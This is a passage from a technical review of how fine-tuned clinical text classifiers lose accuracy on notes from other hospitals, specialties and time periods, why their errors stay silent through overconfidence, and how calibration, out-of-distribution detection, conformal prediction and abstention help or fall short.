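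The correction assumes that clinicians at both places describe the condition in the same way, which is often doubtful. A specialist clinic tends to see severe cases and describe them at length, while a general clinic sees milder ones and may mention them in only half a sentence. Recall would then be lower at the general clinic, along with prevalence.

### Cues that belong to one site

A classifier can also do well at home for reasons that have nothing to do with medicine. Suppose developers pool notes from a specialist unit, where 40% of patients have a condition, with notes from a general ward, where 10% do. Only the unit's notes begin with a certain template heading. The heading helps to predict the label, so fine-tuning gives it a weight of

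log[(0.40 / 0.60) / (0.10 / 0.90)] = log 6 = 1.79

Relying on this cue would improve the classifier's accuracy on held-out notes from the same two places. If the ward later adopts the unit's template, the classifier will estimate a 40% risk for a ward patient whose true risk is 10%.

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) calls this problem "confounding by provenance", in which a model links features that reveal a note's source with how common the label is at that source. The problem can also occur within a single institution. The same research group had earlier reduced it in a classifier that looked for discussions of patients' goals of care in notes from different services of one institution.

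*Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a way to look for such cues. The researchers froze their models and trained a simple linear classifier to predict, from the vectors alone, which hospital a patient had attended. They then trained a model to keep that information out of its vectors. At a hospital left out of training, this model's AUC was 2.3 points higher than a standard model's, and its calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and actual outcomes) was 29% lower. Performance at the training hospitals hardly changed. Hiding the hospital worked better here than hiding gender did in *Hurtful Words*, perhaps because the name of the hospital is seldom medical evidence and a patient's sex often is. But this result comes from only one held-out hospital. In the same experiments, pre-training on masked data gave no extra protection,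 even though it used more data.

### When the same word means something else

The clearest example of changed meaning comes from a classifier for biased language. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) started with 55 words that earlier research had linked to judgements about patients, such as "pleasant" and "noncompliant". They searched for these words in delivery notes from Mount Sinai, a New York health system, and extracted the text around each match. Clinicians labelled 1,015 of these snippets as stigmatising, privileging (positive about the patient) or neutral. The researchers fine-tuned several models on 60% of the labelled snippets, then tested them on the rest and on 275 snippets from MIMIC-IV.

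In the obstetric notes, "difficult" was neutral when it described a "difficult extraction", meaning a hard delivery, but in MIMIC-IV it was stigmatising when a clinician called a patient "a difficult historian". "Angry" was always stigmatising in the obstetric snippets but sometimes neutral in MIMIC-IV, and "believes" went from always neutral to sometimes stigmatising. GatorTron often failed to label such words correctly when their label changed in MIMIC-IV.

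The table shows F1 averaged over the three labels. "Word named" means the input identified which word to judge. Med42 is a version of Meta's Llama with medical training.

| Model | Obstetric notes | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, fine-tuned, word named | 0.957 | 0.660 |
| GatorTron, standard fine-tuning | 0.946 | 0.677 |
| BERT, fine-tuned, word named | 0.946 | 0.593 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), fine-tuned, word named | 0.953 | 0.557 |
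| Llama 3.3 (70 billion), prompted, word named | 0.778 | 0.599 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion), prompted with obstetric examples | 0.835 | 0.592 |
| Med42 (70 billion), prompted, word named | 0.724 | 0.587 |
| Med42 (70 billion), prompted with obstetric examples | 0.870 | 0.618 |

GatorTron's best obstetric score fell by 31% on MIMIC-IV. Landi and colleagues report a 44% fall, which is roughly the result of dividing the loss by the lower score instead of the higher one.

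Llama 3.3 and Med42 were prompted without examples, so they had learned nothing from the obstetric labels, yet they still lost 18 and 14 points on MIMIC-IV. The Boston snippets were evidently harder to classify even for models without obstetric training, and perhaps half of GatorTron's 30-point loss reflects that difficulty rather than a failure to adapt.

Differences in sampling are one likely reason accuracy fell. The researchers drew the obstetric snippets at random, so common words dominated, with one word supplying 127 of them. For MIMIC-IV they took five snippets for each of the 55 words, which gave rare words as much weight as common ones. Thirteen of those words, accounting for 65 of the 275 snippets, did not occur in the obstetric set. GatorTron handled seven of the 13 correctly, and its errors on the other six often involved psychiatric notes. The mix of labels also differed. Stigmatising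 snippets made up 19% of the obstetric set and 27% of the MIMIC-IV set, while privileging snippets made up 27% and 13%. The researchers measured agreement between the labelling clinicians only on obstetric snippets, so the consistency of the MIMIC-IV labels is unknown.

Landi and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the change of specialty, because a GatorTron trained on MIMIC-IV, which covers many specialties, lost only 11% on the obstetric notes, falling from 0.803 to 0.714. But both experiments changed the hospital as well as the specialty, so they cannot separate the two causes. Much of the difference in loss also comes from the MIMIC-IV model's lower starting score, which is itself uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.91). The scores on unfamiliar notes were fairly close, at 0.660 and 0.714. The researchers acknowledge that they would need more specialties from a single health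 system to find the source of the change.

GatorTron's pre-training text included MIMIC notes, so its encoder had already processed a great deal of writing from the Boston hospital. The classifier built on it still did poorly there. Pre-training an encoder on a hospital's notes does not replace training the classifier on labelled examples from that hospital.

### Epilepsy notes by other doctors

One study of epilepsy notes separates the effect of specialty from that of hospital. In *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*, Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT-like models on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania. One model classified patients as free of seizures, still having them, or impossible to classify from the note. Others extracted the text that gave seizure frequency and the date of the last seizure.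 The researchers then ran the unchanged models on 100 notes by other neurologists and 100 by clinicians outside neurology, all at the same institution.

| | Epilepsy specialists | Other neurologists | Other clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes impossible to classify | 8% | 20% | 35% |
| Notes that state a seizure frequency | 36% | 14% | 7% |
| Notes that date the last seizure | 50% | 48% | 36% |
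| Change in agreement on seizure freedom | | −0.17 | −0.29 |
| Change in F1 for seizure frequency | | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| Change in F1 for last seizure | | −0.07 | −0.09 |

The share of notes on which the classifier matched the human label fell by 0.17 for the other neurologists and by a further 0.12 for the remaining clinicians. Human readers had much less trouble. Two annotators agreed with each other equally well on notes from both groups of neurologists (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) and slightly less well on the remaining clinicians' notes (0.74).

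The rise in the seizure-frequency score is misleading. The model was equally good in all three groups at recognising when a note contained no answer. When there was an answer, it matched the text significantly less well in non-specialists' notes. The average rose only because most non-specialists' notes contained no answer.

As an invented example, suppose the model scores 0.95 on notes without an answer and 0.70 on specialists' notes with one. If 36% of notes contain an answer, the average score is 0.86. If the score on notes with an answer then drops to 0.55 and only 7% of notes contain one, the average rises to 0.92, although the model has become worse at the only part of the job that produces information.

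Xie and colleagues also measured how closely each note resembled the training notes in spelling and meaning, separately for the sentence that held the answer and for the text around it. Seizure freedom was misclassified more often in notes that resembled the training notes less, and the link was strongest for the surrounding text. For example, a cardiologist may describe a seizure in much the same words as an epilepsy specialist, but within a note about heart failure. The researchers tested each measure of similarity on its own, so the analysis cannot show how much of the loss of accuracy each one explains.

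They then tested on 100 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan. Agreement on seizure freedom fell by 0.12, which was less than the drop between notes by two kinds of neurologist at the same hospital. Agreement was almost unchanged from the original hospital for finding seizure frequency (0.89, compared with 0.90) and the last seizure (0.87, compared with 0.88). This supports the view that the writer's specialty can matter more than the hospital.

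Some of the loss of accuracy at Michigan may have come from note format alone. The Pennsylvania software finds the patient's history by its section heading, and some Michigan notes lacked those headings. The researchers rewrote that step, but even then only 85% of the extracted passages contained all the right information, so the classifier received incomplete evidence for the rest. The Michigan check was also less strict, because one of the researchers judged the output directly instead of labelling the notes beforehand.

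### Uneven results inside one health system

A model trained on large amounts of local text can still perform unevenly. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) started with NYUTron, a model pre-trained only on one health system's notes. They fine-tuned it to predict readmission from doctors' admission notes, using 161,773 labelled notes from four hospitals in that system. They tested it on new patients from the six months after the training period.

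The table compares this shared classifier with four local ones, each fine-tuned on a single hospital's notes. A calibration error of 0.21 means that a classifier's stated confidence differs from its actual accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points.

| Hospital | Labelled notes | AUC, shared | AUC, local | Calibration error, shared | Calibration error, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 74.6% | 74.0% | 0.21 | 0.12 |
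| 2 | 51,545 | 73.0% | 73.2% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 69.9% | 71.6% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 51.2% | 57.2% | 0.42 | 0.22 |

At Hospital 4, the shared classifier performed barely better than chance. Local fine-tuning added six points there, 1.7 points at Hospital 3, and almost nothing at the two larger hospitals. Calibration improved more widely, with large gains at three of the four hospitals. For the two small hospitals, local fine-tuning used only 2% to 3% as many labelled notes as the shared classifier had.

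The study gives no confidence intervals for these figures. If Hospital 4 had the same share of test notes as of training notes, its result is based on about 440 notes and 63 readmissions. An AUC calculated from so few could be off by about eight points either way. Chance can't explain the gap between Hospital 4 and the others, but it might explain the gain from local fine-tuning there.

Unfamiliar wording does not explain Hospital 4's result. Rahman and colleagues measured the encoder's perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text's words well, and found almost the same value at all four hospitals (2.97 to 3.07). Sample size does not explain everything either, because Hospital 1 still had better results than Hospital 2 when they fine-tuned on equal numbers of notes from each.

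Time appears to have mattered more. On randomly chosen notes from the training years, the shared classifier reached an AUC of 70.9% at Hospital 4, about 20 points higher than on the later patients. The pre-training text may have included notes from some of the patients in the random test, which would have made that test easier. The researchers also added about 100,000 similar notes from the other hospitals to the training sets of the two small hospitals. This raised AUC by about four points on the random notes but lowered it on later patients, so a developer who tested only on random notes would have adopted a change that made the classifier worse in use.

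Results also varied by patient group.

| Group | Labelled notes | Readmitted | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 35 | 16,707 | 8.5% | 80.8% | 0.26 |
| Over 60 | 79,858 | 20.0% | 64.8% | 0.22 |
| Private insurance | 105,328 | 11.2% | 76.4% | 0.22 |
| Government insurance | 54,705 | 20.3% | 65.2% | 0.22 |
| Low burden of chronic illness | 110,258 | 9.4% | 74.8% | 0.25 |
| Severe burden of chronic illness | 4,525 | 33.0% | 58.1% | 0.19 |

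The classifier had its lowest AUC of any age group among people over 60, and a lack of examples cannot be the reason, because they supplied almost half of the labelled notes. A better explanation is that older patients are harder to rank against each other. An AUC for all patients includes many easy comparisons, such as a healthy 25-year-old with a frail 80-year-old, but within the older group nearly everyone is at some risk. The gap for government insurance probably has partly the same cause, since that category includes Medicare. The group the classifier served worst depends on the measure, because calibration was worse for patients aged 18 to 35 than for those over 60, and worse for patients with a low burden of chronic illness than for those with a severe one.

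Differences by race were mostly smaller. AUC was 72.7% for white patients, 71.7% for Black patients and 76.6% for Asian patients. It was 57.8% for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, a group with only 704 labelled notes.

All four hospitals had contributed notes to both pre-training and fine-tuning. The study therefore measures how performance varies within the training domain, together with any change over a few months. It reports no results for hospitals outside the system.

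### A large loss described as a success

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model*, built a classifier that assigns codes from the Abbreviated Injury Scale, an international system for recording the location and severity of injuries. They trained it on 10,827 records from Daping Hospital in Chongqing, China. Its accuracy was 0.897 on later records from the same hospital but 0.713 on 244 patients from the Chongqing Emergency Center, in the same city, and its F1 fell from 0.843 to 0.680.

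The share of wrong codes rose from 10% to 29%. With 244 patients, the margin of error is about six points, so chance cannot explain the increase. Tang and colleagues write that performance "slightly" decreased and conclude that the model has "strong generalization ability".

The researchers suggest that differences in the data between the two institutions may be responsible. One large difference is the share of injuries caused by traffic crashes, which was 14% in the training set, 17% in the home test set and 44% at the Emergency Center. This difference alone could explain the result only if the classifier got nearly every other case right at home and more than 60% of crash cases wrong. Differences in wording are more likely to be the main cause. When the researchers removed the diagnosis text from the input, accuracy at home dropped to 0.603, so the classifier depends heavily on how doctors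 phrase a diagnosis. It also had to choose among 337 codes with an average of 32 training examples each, too few to cover much variation in phrasing.

A related classifier did better at the same outside centre. *Rapid trauma classification under data scarcity* describes a BERT model that sorts casualties by the level of care they need, a much coarser decision than assigning an injury code. On 245 patients from the Emergency Center, its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.4% and its F1 from 86.9 to 80.4. AUC fell more, from 0.949 to 0.848, which suggests that the model's ranking of patients worsened more than the drop in accuracy shows.

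### Classifiers that held up

Three other projects found almost no loss of accuracy. In *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors*, Yuan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Bio_ClinicalBERT to recognise the type of infection from the reason doctors enter when they prescribe an antibiotic. The model was trained on data from three Oxford hospitals and scored an F1 of 0.97 there and 0.98 at a hospital in Banbury, about 30 miles away.

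The entries are short and repetitive. The ten most common, including "UTI" and "Sepsis", made up 41% of the Oxford prescriptions, and the 4,000 phrases the researchers labelled covered 84%. Oxford and Banbury are also in the same county, and their data come from the same research database. The Banbury test set may have been easier. GPT-4, prompted without training examples, scored 0.71 in Oxford and 0.86 in Banbury, and general BERT rose from 0.93 to 0.97. If so, a classifier could score the same in both places despite performing worse on entries of equal difficulty.

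Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, fine-tuned the last layer of Bio_ClinicalBERT on operation reports from the Cleveland Clinic's main campus. For common procedures, the model's F1 was 0.886 on the main campus, 0.924 at Fairview and 0.887 at Hillcrest, two smaller hospitals in the same health system. The case mix did differ, with bypass operations making up 35% of cases on the main campus and about 46% at the other two hospitals.

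The test at the smaller hospitals left out procedures that occur in fewer than 5% of cases. On the main campus, those had an average F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.84 for common ones. The classifier also did badly on the oldest version of the surgical registry that supplied its labels, where precision averaged over all levels of recall was 0.63, compared with at least 0.96 for the four later versions. Surgical practice had changed in the meantime, and so had the meaning of the labels within the same hospital, because a later version of the registry separated aortic root operations from aortic valve operations.

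The most convincing positive result comes from reports on head CT scans. In *Development and Validation of a Model to Identify Critical Brain Injuries*, Torres-Lopez, Rovenolt and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer at Yale to find terms in these reports for injuries and their size, location and age. Its F1 was 98.4 at Yale, 99.0 at Massachusetts General Hospital and 98.2 at the University of Wisconsin. The task was narrow, since the model looked for 469 terms from a fixed dictionary. A second program applied hand-written rules to those terms to classify injuries in the report as present, possible or absent. Its F1 fell from about 96 to 93 on reports from outside Yale.

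### What separates the two groups

The table sets these results side by side. The measures differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Study | Task | At home | Outside | What the outside data shared with the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landi and colleagues | Tone of a word | 0.957 | 0.660 | Language and word list |
| Tang and colleagues | Injury code | 0.897 | 0.713 | City and record structure |
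| *Rapid trauma classification under data scarcity* | Level of care | 0.912 | 0.874 | Record structure |
| Xie and colleagues | Finding seizure frequency | 0.90 | 0.89 | Specialty |
| Yuan and colleagues | Type of infection | 0.97 | 0.98 | County, database and form field |
| Lee and colleagues | Common heart operations | 0.886 | 0.924 and 0.887 | Health system and note type |
| Torres-Lopez and colleagues | Brain-injury terms | 0.984 | 0.990 and 0.982 | Note type and dictionary |

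Geographic distance is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a classifier will lose. The injury classifier lost 18 points within one city, while the brain-scan model lost almost nothing between states. In the successful cases, the answer usually appears in the text in one of a limited number of standard phrases, and the same kind of clinician wrote the notes for the same purpose. The loss is larger when the program has to interpret a whole passage. Xie's team found this at Michigan, where accuracy held up for extracting text but not for judging seizure freedom. The same difference appeared between the brain-scan project's two programs.

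Research on removing identifying details from notes shows a similar contrast within a single model. *SHIELD* (2026) tested an encoder on another institution's notes and reports scores of 0.99 for phone numbers, 0.96 for identification numbers and 0.94 for dates, but 0.02 for hospital names. Phone numbers look much the same everywhere, while hospital names differ by region. The score for hospital names somewhat exaggerates the problem because the two datasets define that category differently, which is a small example of a label's meaning changing between datasets.

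The number of examples per category probably matters too. The antibiotic classifier had 4,000 labelled phrases for 11 types of entry, while the injury classifier had about 32 records per code. But this account comes from looking back at a handful of studies, and two of the three clear successes came from tests at neighbouring or affiliated hospitals, so it could easily fail to predict the next result.

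One external test is weak evidence that a classifier will work elsewhere. *Clinical Intent Extraction* (2026) trained a simple word-count classifier on four collections of clinical text and tested it on a fifth, rotating through all five. Average accuracy at naming the type of a passage was 71%, compared with 79% when training and test passages came from the same pool. The five results were 92%, 86%, 80%, 54% and 43%. Someone who had tried only one of the first three would have concluded that the classifier worked as well on text from a new source as on text from the sources it was trained on. The two worst results came from free-text treatment plans and from dialogue. The researchers could not tell how much of the loss came from different language, a different mix of labels or different labelling habits. A language model might do better than word counts, but the spread is a reason not to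 rely on a single outside site. A hospital could not tell from the classifier's output that accuracy varies this much.

### How varied the training text really is

Developers have tried to make encoders more robust by pre-training them on more varied text. Sounack and colleagues present BioClinical ModernBERT as a remedy for reliance on a single hospital's data, since its 20 clinical datasets come from several countries. Their data table gives the number of tokens in each dataset.

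| Source | Tokens (millions) | Share of clinical text |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 1,765.7 | 61.2% |
| MIMIC-III | 1,047.7 | 36.3% |
| CheXpert Plus (US chest X-ray reports) | 60.6 | 2.1% |
| The other 17 datasets together | about 9.7 | 0.3% |

About 98% of the clinical text comes from one hospital in Boston. The five datasets from Britain, Canada, Australia and Korea total fewer than a million tokens, or about 0.03%, and most of that is simulated interviews. Sounack and colleagues acknowledge that MIMIC's dominance limits the diversity they achieved.

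Their benchmarks do not show whether the added variety helps. BioClinical ModernBERT's largest gain over Bio_ClinicalBERT was on labelling patient notes that also come from MIMIC-III. Only one test uses notes from a named hospital outside the pre-training data, and these are chest X-ray reports from Harborview in Seattle. After fine-tuning on local examples, BioClinical ModernBERT scored 95.1 on that test and Bio_ClinicalBERT scored 95.0.

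More varied pre-training text might still help, but the evidence for more varied labelled examples is stronger. Xie and colleagues cite one study in which models trained on reports from four hospitals outperformed models trained on reports from one, and another that found the same for several medical specialties. A hospital choosing between two classifiers would learn more from the source of the labelled notes than from the number of datasets used to pre-train the encoder.

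## Why the failure gives no warning

A classifier's errors on unfamiliar notes usually look the same as its correct answers, which makes them hard for a hospital to work around. A silent failure is a wrong output that nobody notices because it has the usual form and an ordinary level of confidence. Such failures can continue for years if the classifier's confidence stays high on the notes it gets wrong, the correct answers arrive late or never, and average scores hide the affected cases.

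A silently wrong label goes into the database beside the correct ones, and even a person who reviews it may accept it out of habit. Other faults give some warning. A crash produces no output. A low-confidence error comes with a probability such as 52%, so the hospital's software can pass the note to a person. A visible decline, such as monthly accuracy falling from 90% to 75%, gives staff a reason to investigate.

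### Every text gets a label

Softmax divides all the probability among the classifier's classes. Suppose a classifier sorts notes into pneumonia, heart failure and asthma, and gives a note scores of 4, 1 and 0. Pneumonia then gets a probability of 94%. A note about a broken wrist also gets three probabilities that add up to one. The classifier cannot output "none of these" unless its developers included that class and trained the classifier on examples of it.

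Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give pneumonia a probability of 94%, although they might mean that the note resembles nothing in the training set. Larger differences quickly bring the top probability close to 100%. Doubling the original scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises pneumonia to 99.7%, so an unusual note whose scores happen to be far apart can get a more confident prediction than a typical one.

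A classifier can also give a high probability to a wrong diagnosis when the right one is missing from its training labels. Suppose 60% of patients whose notes read a certain way have a new disease, 36% have pneumonia and 4% have heart failure. A classifier trained only on the two known diseases learns how common they are relative to each other, so it gives pneumonia a probability of 0.36 / 0.40, or 90%. A diagnosis of pneumonia is wrong for 64% of these patients. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no fixed cut-off on the top probability reliably solves this problem. If the known diseases are equally likely, for example, the classifier gives the same output whether the chance of the missing disease is 1% or 99%.

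A probability of 0.5 can mean either that the evidence conflicts or that there is none. Hu and Khan (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, illustrate this with an imagined classifier of restaurant reviews. Before any correction, it rates the sentence "Deep learning is data hungry" as positive with a probability of 0.99. A well-calibrated version gives 0.5 to that sentence, which contains no relevant evidence, but also to a review with conflicting evidence, which calls a restaurant bad and its food acceptable. A doctor might order another test for a patient with conflicting evidence, whereas a note with no relevant evidence should not have gone to that classifier at all.

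### A theorem about confidence far from the data

There is also a mathematical reason to expect high confidence on strange inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the class scores are a linear function of the input x:

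f(x) = Vx + a

If x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the top score and the others grows in proportion to α. If the gap between two classes is 0.5α, the confidence is 62% when α is 1 and 99.3% when α is 10. The theorem is that, for almost any starting input, the probability of some class approaches 100% as α grows. It requires only that no two classes have identical rows in V, because identical rows would make their scores rise and fall together.

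The proof does not apply unchanged to a BERT-style classifier. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, but a text has a maximum length and its tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. It also requires the network to be linear within regions, and attention is not. Most importantly, these encoders apply layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size and so limits how large the final scores can become.

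That limit still allows probabilities close to 100%. A vector of 768 numbers with a variance of one has a length of 27.7. If the weights for two classes differ by a vector of length 0.2, the gap between their scores can reach 5.5, which gives a probability of 99.6%. The theorem therefore makes overconfidence in clinical encoders plausible but doesn't prove it, and only tests can show how common it is.

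### Confidence measured on unfamiliar texts

The most relevant medical test dates from September 2025, and its authors have since revised it. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, asked language models to assign descriptions of symptoms to one of six conditions, including asthma, arthritis and dengue. They then supplied plausible descriptions of other problems, such as migraine. They measured the spread of the probabilities by their entropy:

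H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability. With six classes, its maximum is 2.58 bits, reached when all six get equal shares. Equal shares would be the ideal response to a migraine. In the revised version, the ordinary probabilities from four models had an average entropy of 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1 bits. If the remaining probability is spread evenly, 1.0 bit corresponds to about 84% on one class and 2.1 bits to about 52%.

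The models did react somewhat to the unfamiliar texts. For three of them, the paper also gives the entropy on texts that belonged to one of the six classes, which was lower, at 0.53 to 0.72 (presumably also in bits). When the researchers asked these three models to state their own probabilities, the entropy was about the same for both kinds of text.

A second test used three mouth conditions and added unrelated dental complaints such as loose dentures. Med42, the only one of the four models with medical training, had an entropy of 0.3 bits out of a maximum of 1.58, which corresponds to putting about 96% of the probability on one condition.

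These were prompted models with 7 to 8 billion weights, so the figures do not apply directly to fine-tuned encoders. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, tested a fine-tuned encoder, though not on medical text. They trained RoBERTa to tell human writing from machine writing in nine subject areas and tested it on a tenth, leaving out each of the ten areas in turn. In 99.4% of 10,000 predictions, the model gave one of the two answers a probability of at least 95%, but only 69% of those confident predictions were correct.

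The detector labelled 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts as machine-written with near-certainty, and these account for almost all of its confident errors. Yet the average AUC was 93.4%, which most readers would take as a good result. AUC measures only how well the scores rank machine texts above human ones. If most human texts score 0.97 and most machine texts score 0.999, the ranking is excellent, but a threshold of 0.5 labels most of the human texts as machine-written. A better threshold would help, but choosing one requires labelled texts from the new subject area.

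The closest evidence for clinical encoders comes from the smallest hospital in the study by Rahman and colleagues, where the shared classifier's confidence was off by an average of 42 percentage points.

### Late answers and reassuring averages

Overconfidence does more harm when hospitals learn the right answers late or never. A readmission label takes 30 days to arrive, and it may never arrive if the patient is readmitted to a different hospital. If a classifier misses a drug reaction described in a note, the mistake may go unnoticed unless someone rereads the note.

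Checking only the flagged notes is misleading because it measures precision but not recall. Suppose a classifier flags 100 notes and staff confirm 90 of them. Its precision is 90%, but its recall could be 90% or 30%, depending on whether the hospital has 100 true cases or 300. To estimate recall, staff must also read a sample of the notes the classifier did not flag.

Predictions can also change the outcomes used to judge them. If a nurse calls every patient the classifier flags, and the calls prevent some readmissions, the correct warnings for those patients will look like false alarms in the records.

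Even complete and prompt answers may not expose the problem if the hospital looks only at an average. Suppose a classifier is right on 92% of familiar notes but only 60% of notes from a newly acquired clinic, which supplies 5% of the total. Overall accuracy falls only to 90.4%, which could pass for ordinary variation. An average can even rise while the classifier gets worse, as it did for one of the epilepsy models.

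### Rescaling the probabilities

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling. Developers divide every score by a number T before applying softmax, and choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled notes. With T = 2, scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 94% to 74%.

This works well on notes like those used to choose T. For example, Sharma and colleagues used a fifth of their case reports to set T for a simple classifier that compares text vectors. On the other four fifths, the calibration error was only 0.0145.

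But T is a single number that suits the average familiar note. If an unfamiliar text gets scores of 8, 2 and 0, dividing by two brings them back to 4, 1 and 0, and the classifier is again 94% confident. Temperature scaling never changes which label scores highest. With two classes, it also doesn't change which notes are the least certain, so a hospital that sends its 10% least certain notes to a person would send the same ones.

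### Detecting foreign notes

Another approach checks whether the text resembles the training set instead of using the classifier's probabilities. A distance detector compares the text's vector with those of its nearest neighbours among the training texts. A density detector estimates how common similar texts were in the training data. Both can detect an unusual text even when the classifier assigns its label a high probability.

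In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier to sort news headlines into seven topics and compared eight detectors on it. The table shows each detector's AUC, which here is the chance that it rates a foreign text as more foreign than a familiar headline.

| Foreign text | Low top probability | Distance to nearest training texts |
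|---|---|---|
| Headlines on other topics | 74.2% | 80.1% |
| Tweets on similar topics | 74.8% | 92.9% |
| Long film reviews | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| Texts in other languages | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Random words from headlines on the same topics | 59.0% | 67.6% |

The distance detector did better in every row, but both methods did poorly on texts close to the training set. If the detector's scores for familiar and foreign texts follow bell curves of equal width, and a hospital accepts false alarms on 5% of familiar texts, a detector with an AUC of 80% would catch only about a third of the foreign ones. With an AUC of 99.8%, it would catch about 99%. The result for random words suggests that these detectors respond mostly to vocabulary and very little to whether a text makes sense.

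A detector would probably catch a French letter or an eye-clinic form sent to a heart-failure classifier. Heart notes from another hospital are much harder to tell apart from the training notes, and a hospital faces this problem when it buys a classifier or merges with a neighbour. When only a word's meaning changes, as with "difficult", no detector that examines only the text can catch the change, because the text contains nothing unusual.

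In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) ran more realistic tests on coded intensive-care records from Amsterdam, without using the notes. They checked whether detectors would recognise patients with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data. The best density detector reached an AUC of over 90%, while three others only exceeded 70%. A hospital would have to choose its detector before the new disease arrived, so the best result is an optimistic guide to what it could expect.

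They also warn that a density detector may flag patients from a class with few training examples as outside the training domain, even though they belong in it. The same could happen to a small ethnic group whose notes are worded differently. Its members would then lose the benefit of the automated system more often, or wait longer for a person to read their notes.

Developers can also train the classifier to give less confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues did this by adding noise images to the training set and penalising confident predictions on them, which also reduced confidence on unrelated pictures. For text, Hu and Khan found that sentences made of random words did not help, so they used varied real text instead. A hospital following their method would need many notes from outside the training domain, ideally only slightly different from its own.

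### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels that is guaranteed to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In its simplest form, developers take 99 labelled notes not used for training and calculate, for each, one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. If that value is 0.8, the set for a new note includes every label with a probability of at least 20%.

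The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that the new notes come from the same source as the 99. It therefore doesn't hold for notes from a different source, which is where a hospital most needs it. For the broken-wrist note with probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2%, the program returns a set containing only pneumonia, which looks like a confident diagnosis.

The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so it can hold overall and still fail for one disease. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) reports an example from photographs of skin lesions. After a change of data source, one version of the method included the correct diagnosis for 96.4% of the cases it accepted, but the figure for actinic keratosis, a skin lesion that can turn into cancer, was 77.0%. In one confirmed case, the model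 gave two possible diagnoses, with an ordinary mole first, and neither was correct.

Their remedy sets a separate, more generous threshold for diseases with poor validation results. It raised the figure for actinic keratosis to 97.0%. They describe this as an observed result because the formal guarantee does not extend to the new source. The disease most affected also varied with the source and the model, so a hospital can't just protect the rarest diseases in its own data.

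### Abstention can widen the gaps between groups

A classifier that abstains declines to answer when its confidence is low and passes the case to a person. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) study abstention as a way to make automated diagnosis more reliable in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*. Abstention can only be as good as the confidence score it uses. Narasimhan and colleagues show that the best rule weighs both uncertainty among the known labels and how much more likely the text is to come from outside the training domain than from within it. The second quantity is hard to estimate because nobody knows in advance what notes from outside that domain will look like.

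Even much better uncertainty measures miss some confident errors. Sharma and colleagues developed a method in which a language model writes sample descriptions for each possible diagnosis and the program compares them with the real case. Its entropy on the migraine-type texts was 2.5 bits, close to the ideal. But on the three mouth conditions, all 12 of its errors were cases of oral cancer that it classified as a mucocele, a harmless cyst. It gave the wrong answer an average probability of 89%, so a rule that passes uncertain cases to a person would have missed most of these errors.

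Abstention can also make a classifier less fair. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets in which classifiers tend to rely on a misleading cue (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020). Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers abstained more often, but accuracy for the lowest-accuracy group rose less than for the others or fell.

In one of the datasets, MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the misleading cue is a negation such as "not". When a BERT classifier labelled every example, its accuracy was 65% in the worst group and 77% in the next worst. When it labelled only the half it was most confident about, accuracy rose to 75% and 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. In a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier abstained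 on more examples.

Abstention removes uncertain answers, whether right or wrong, and leaves confident errors in place. Here is an invented example with 100 patients in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 70 | 30 |
| Right but unsure | 20 | 35 |
| Wrong and unsure | 8 | 15 |
| Wrong but confident | 2 | 20 |
| Accuracy without abstention | 90% | 65% |
| Accuracy on the cases it answers | 70 / 72 = 97% | 30 / 50 = 60% |

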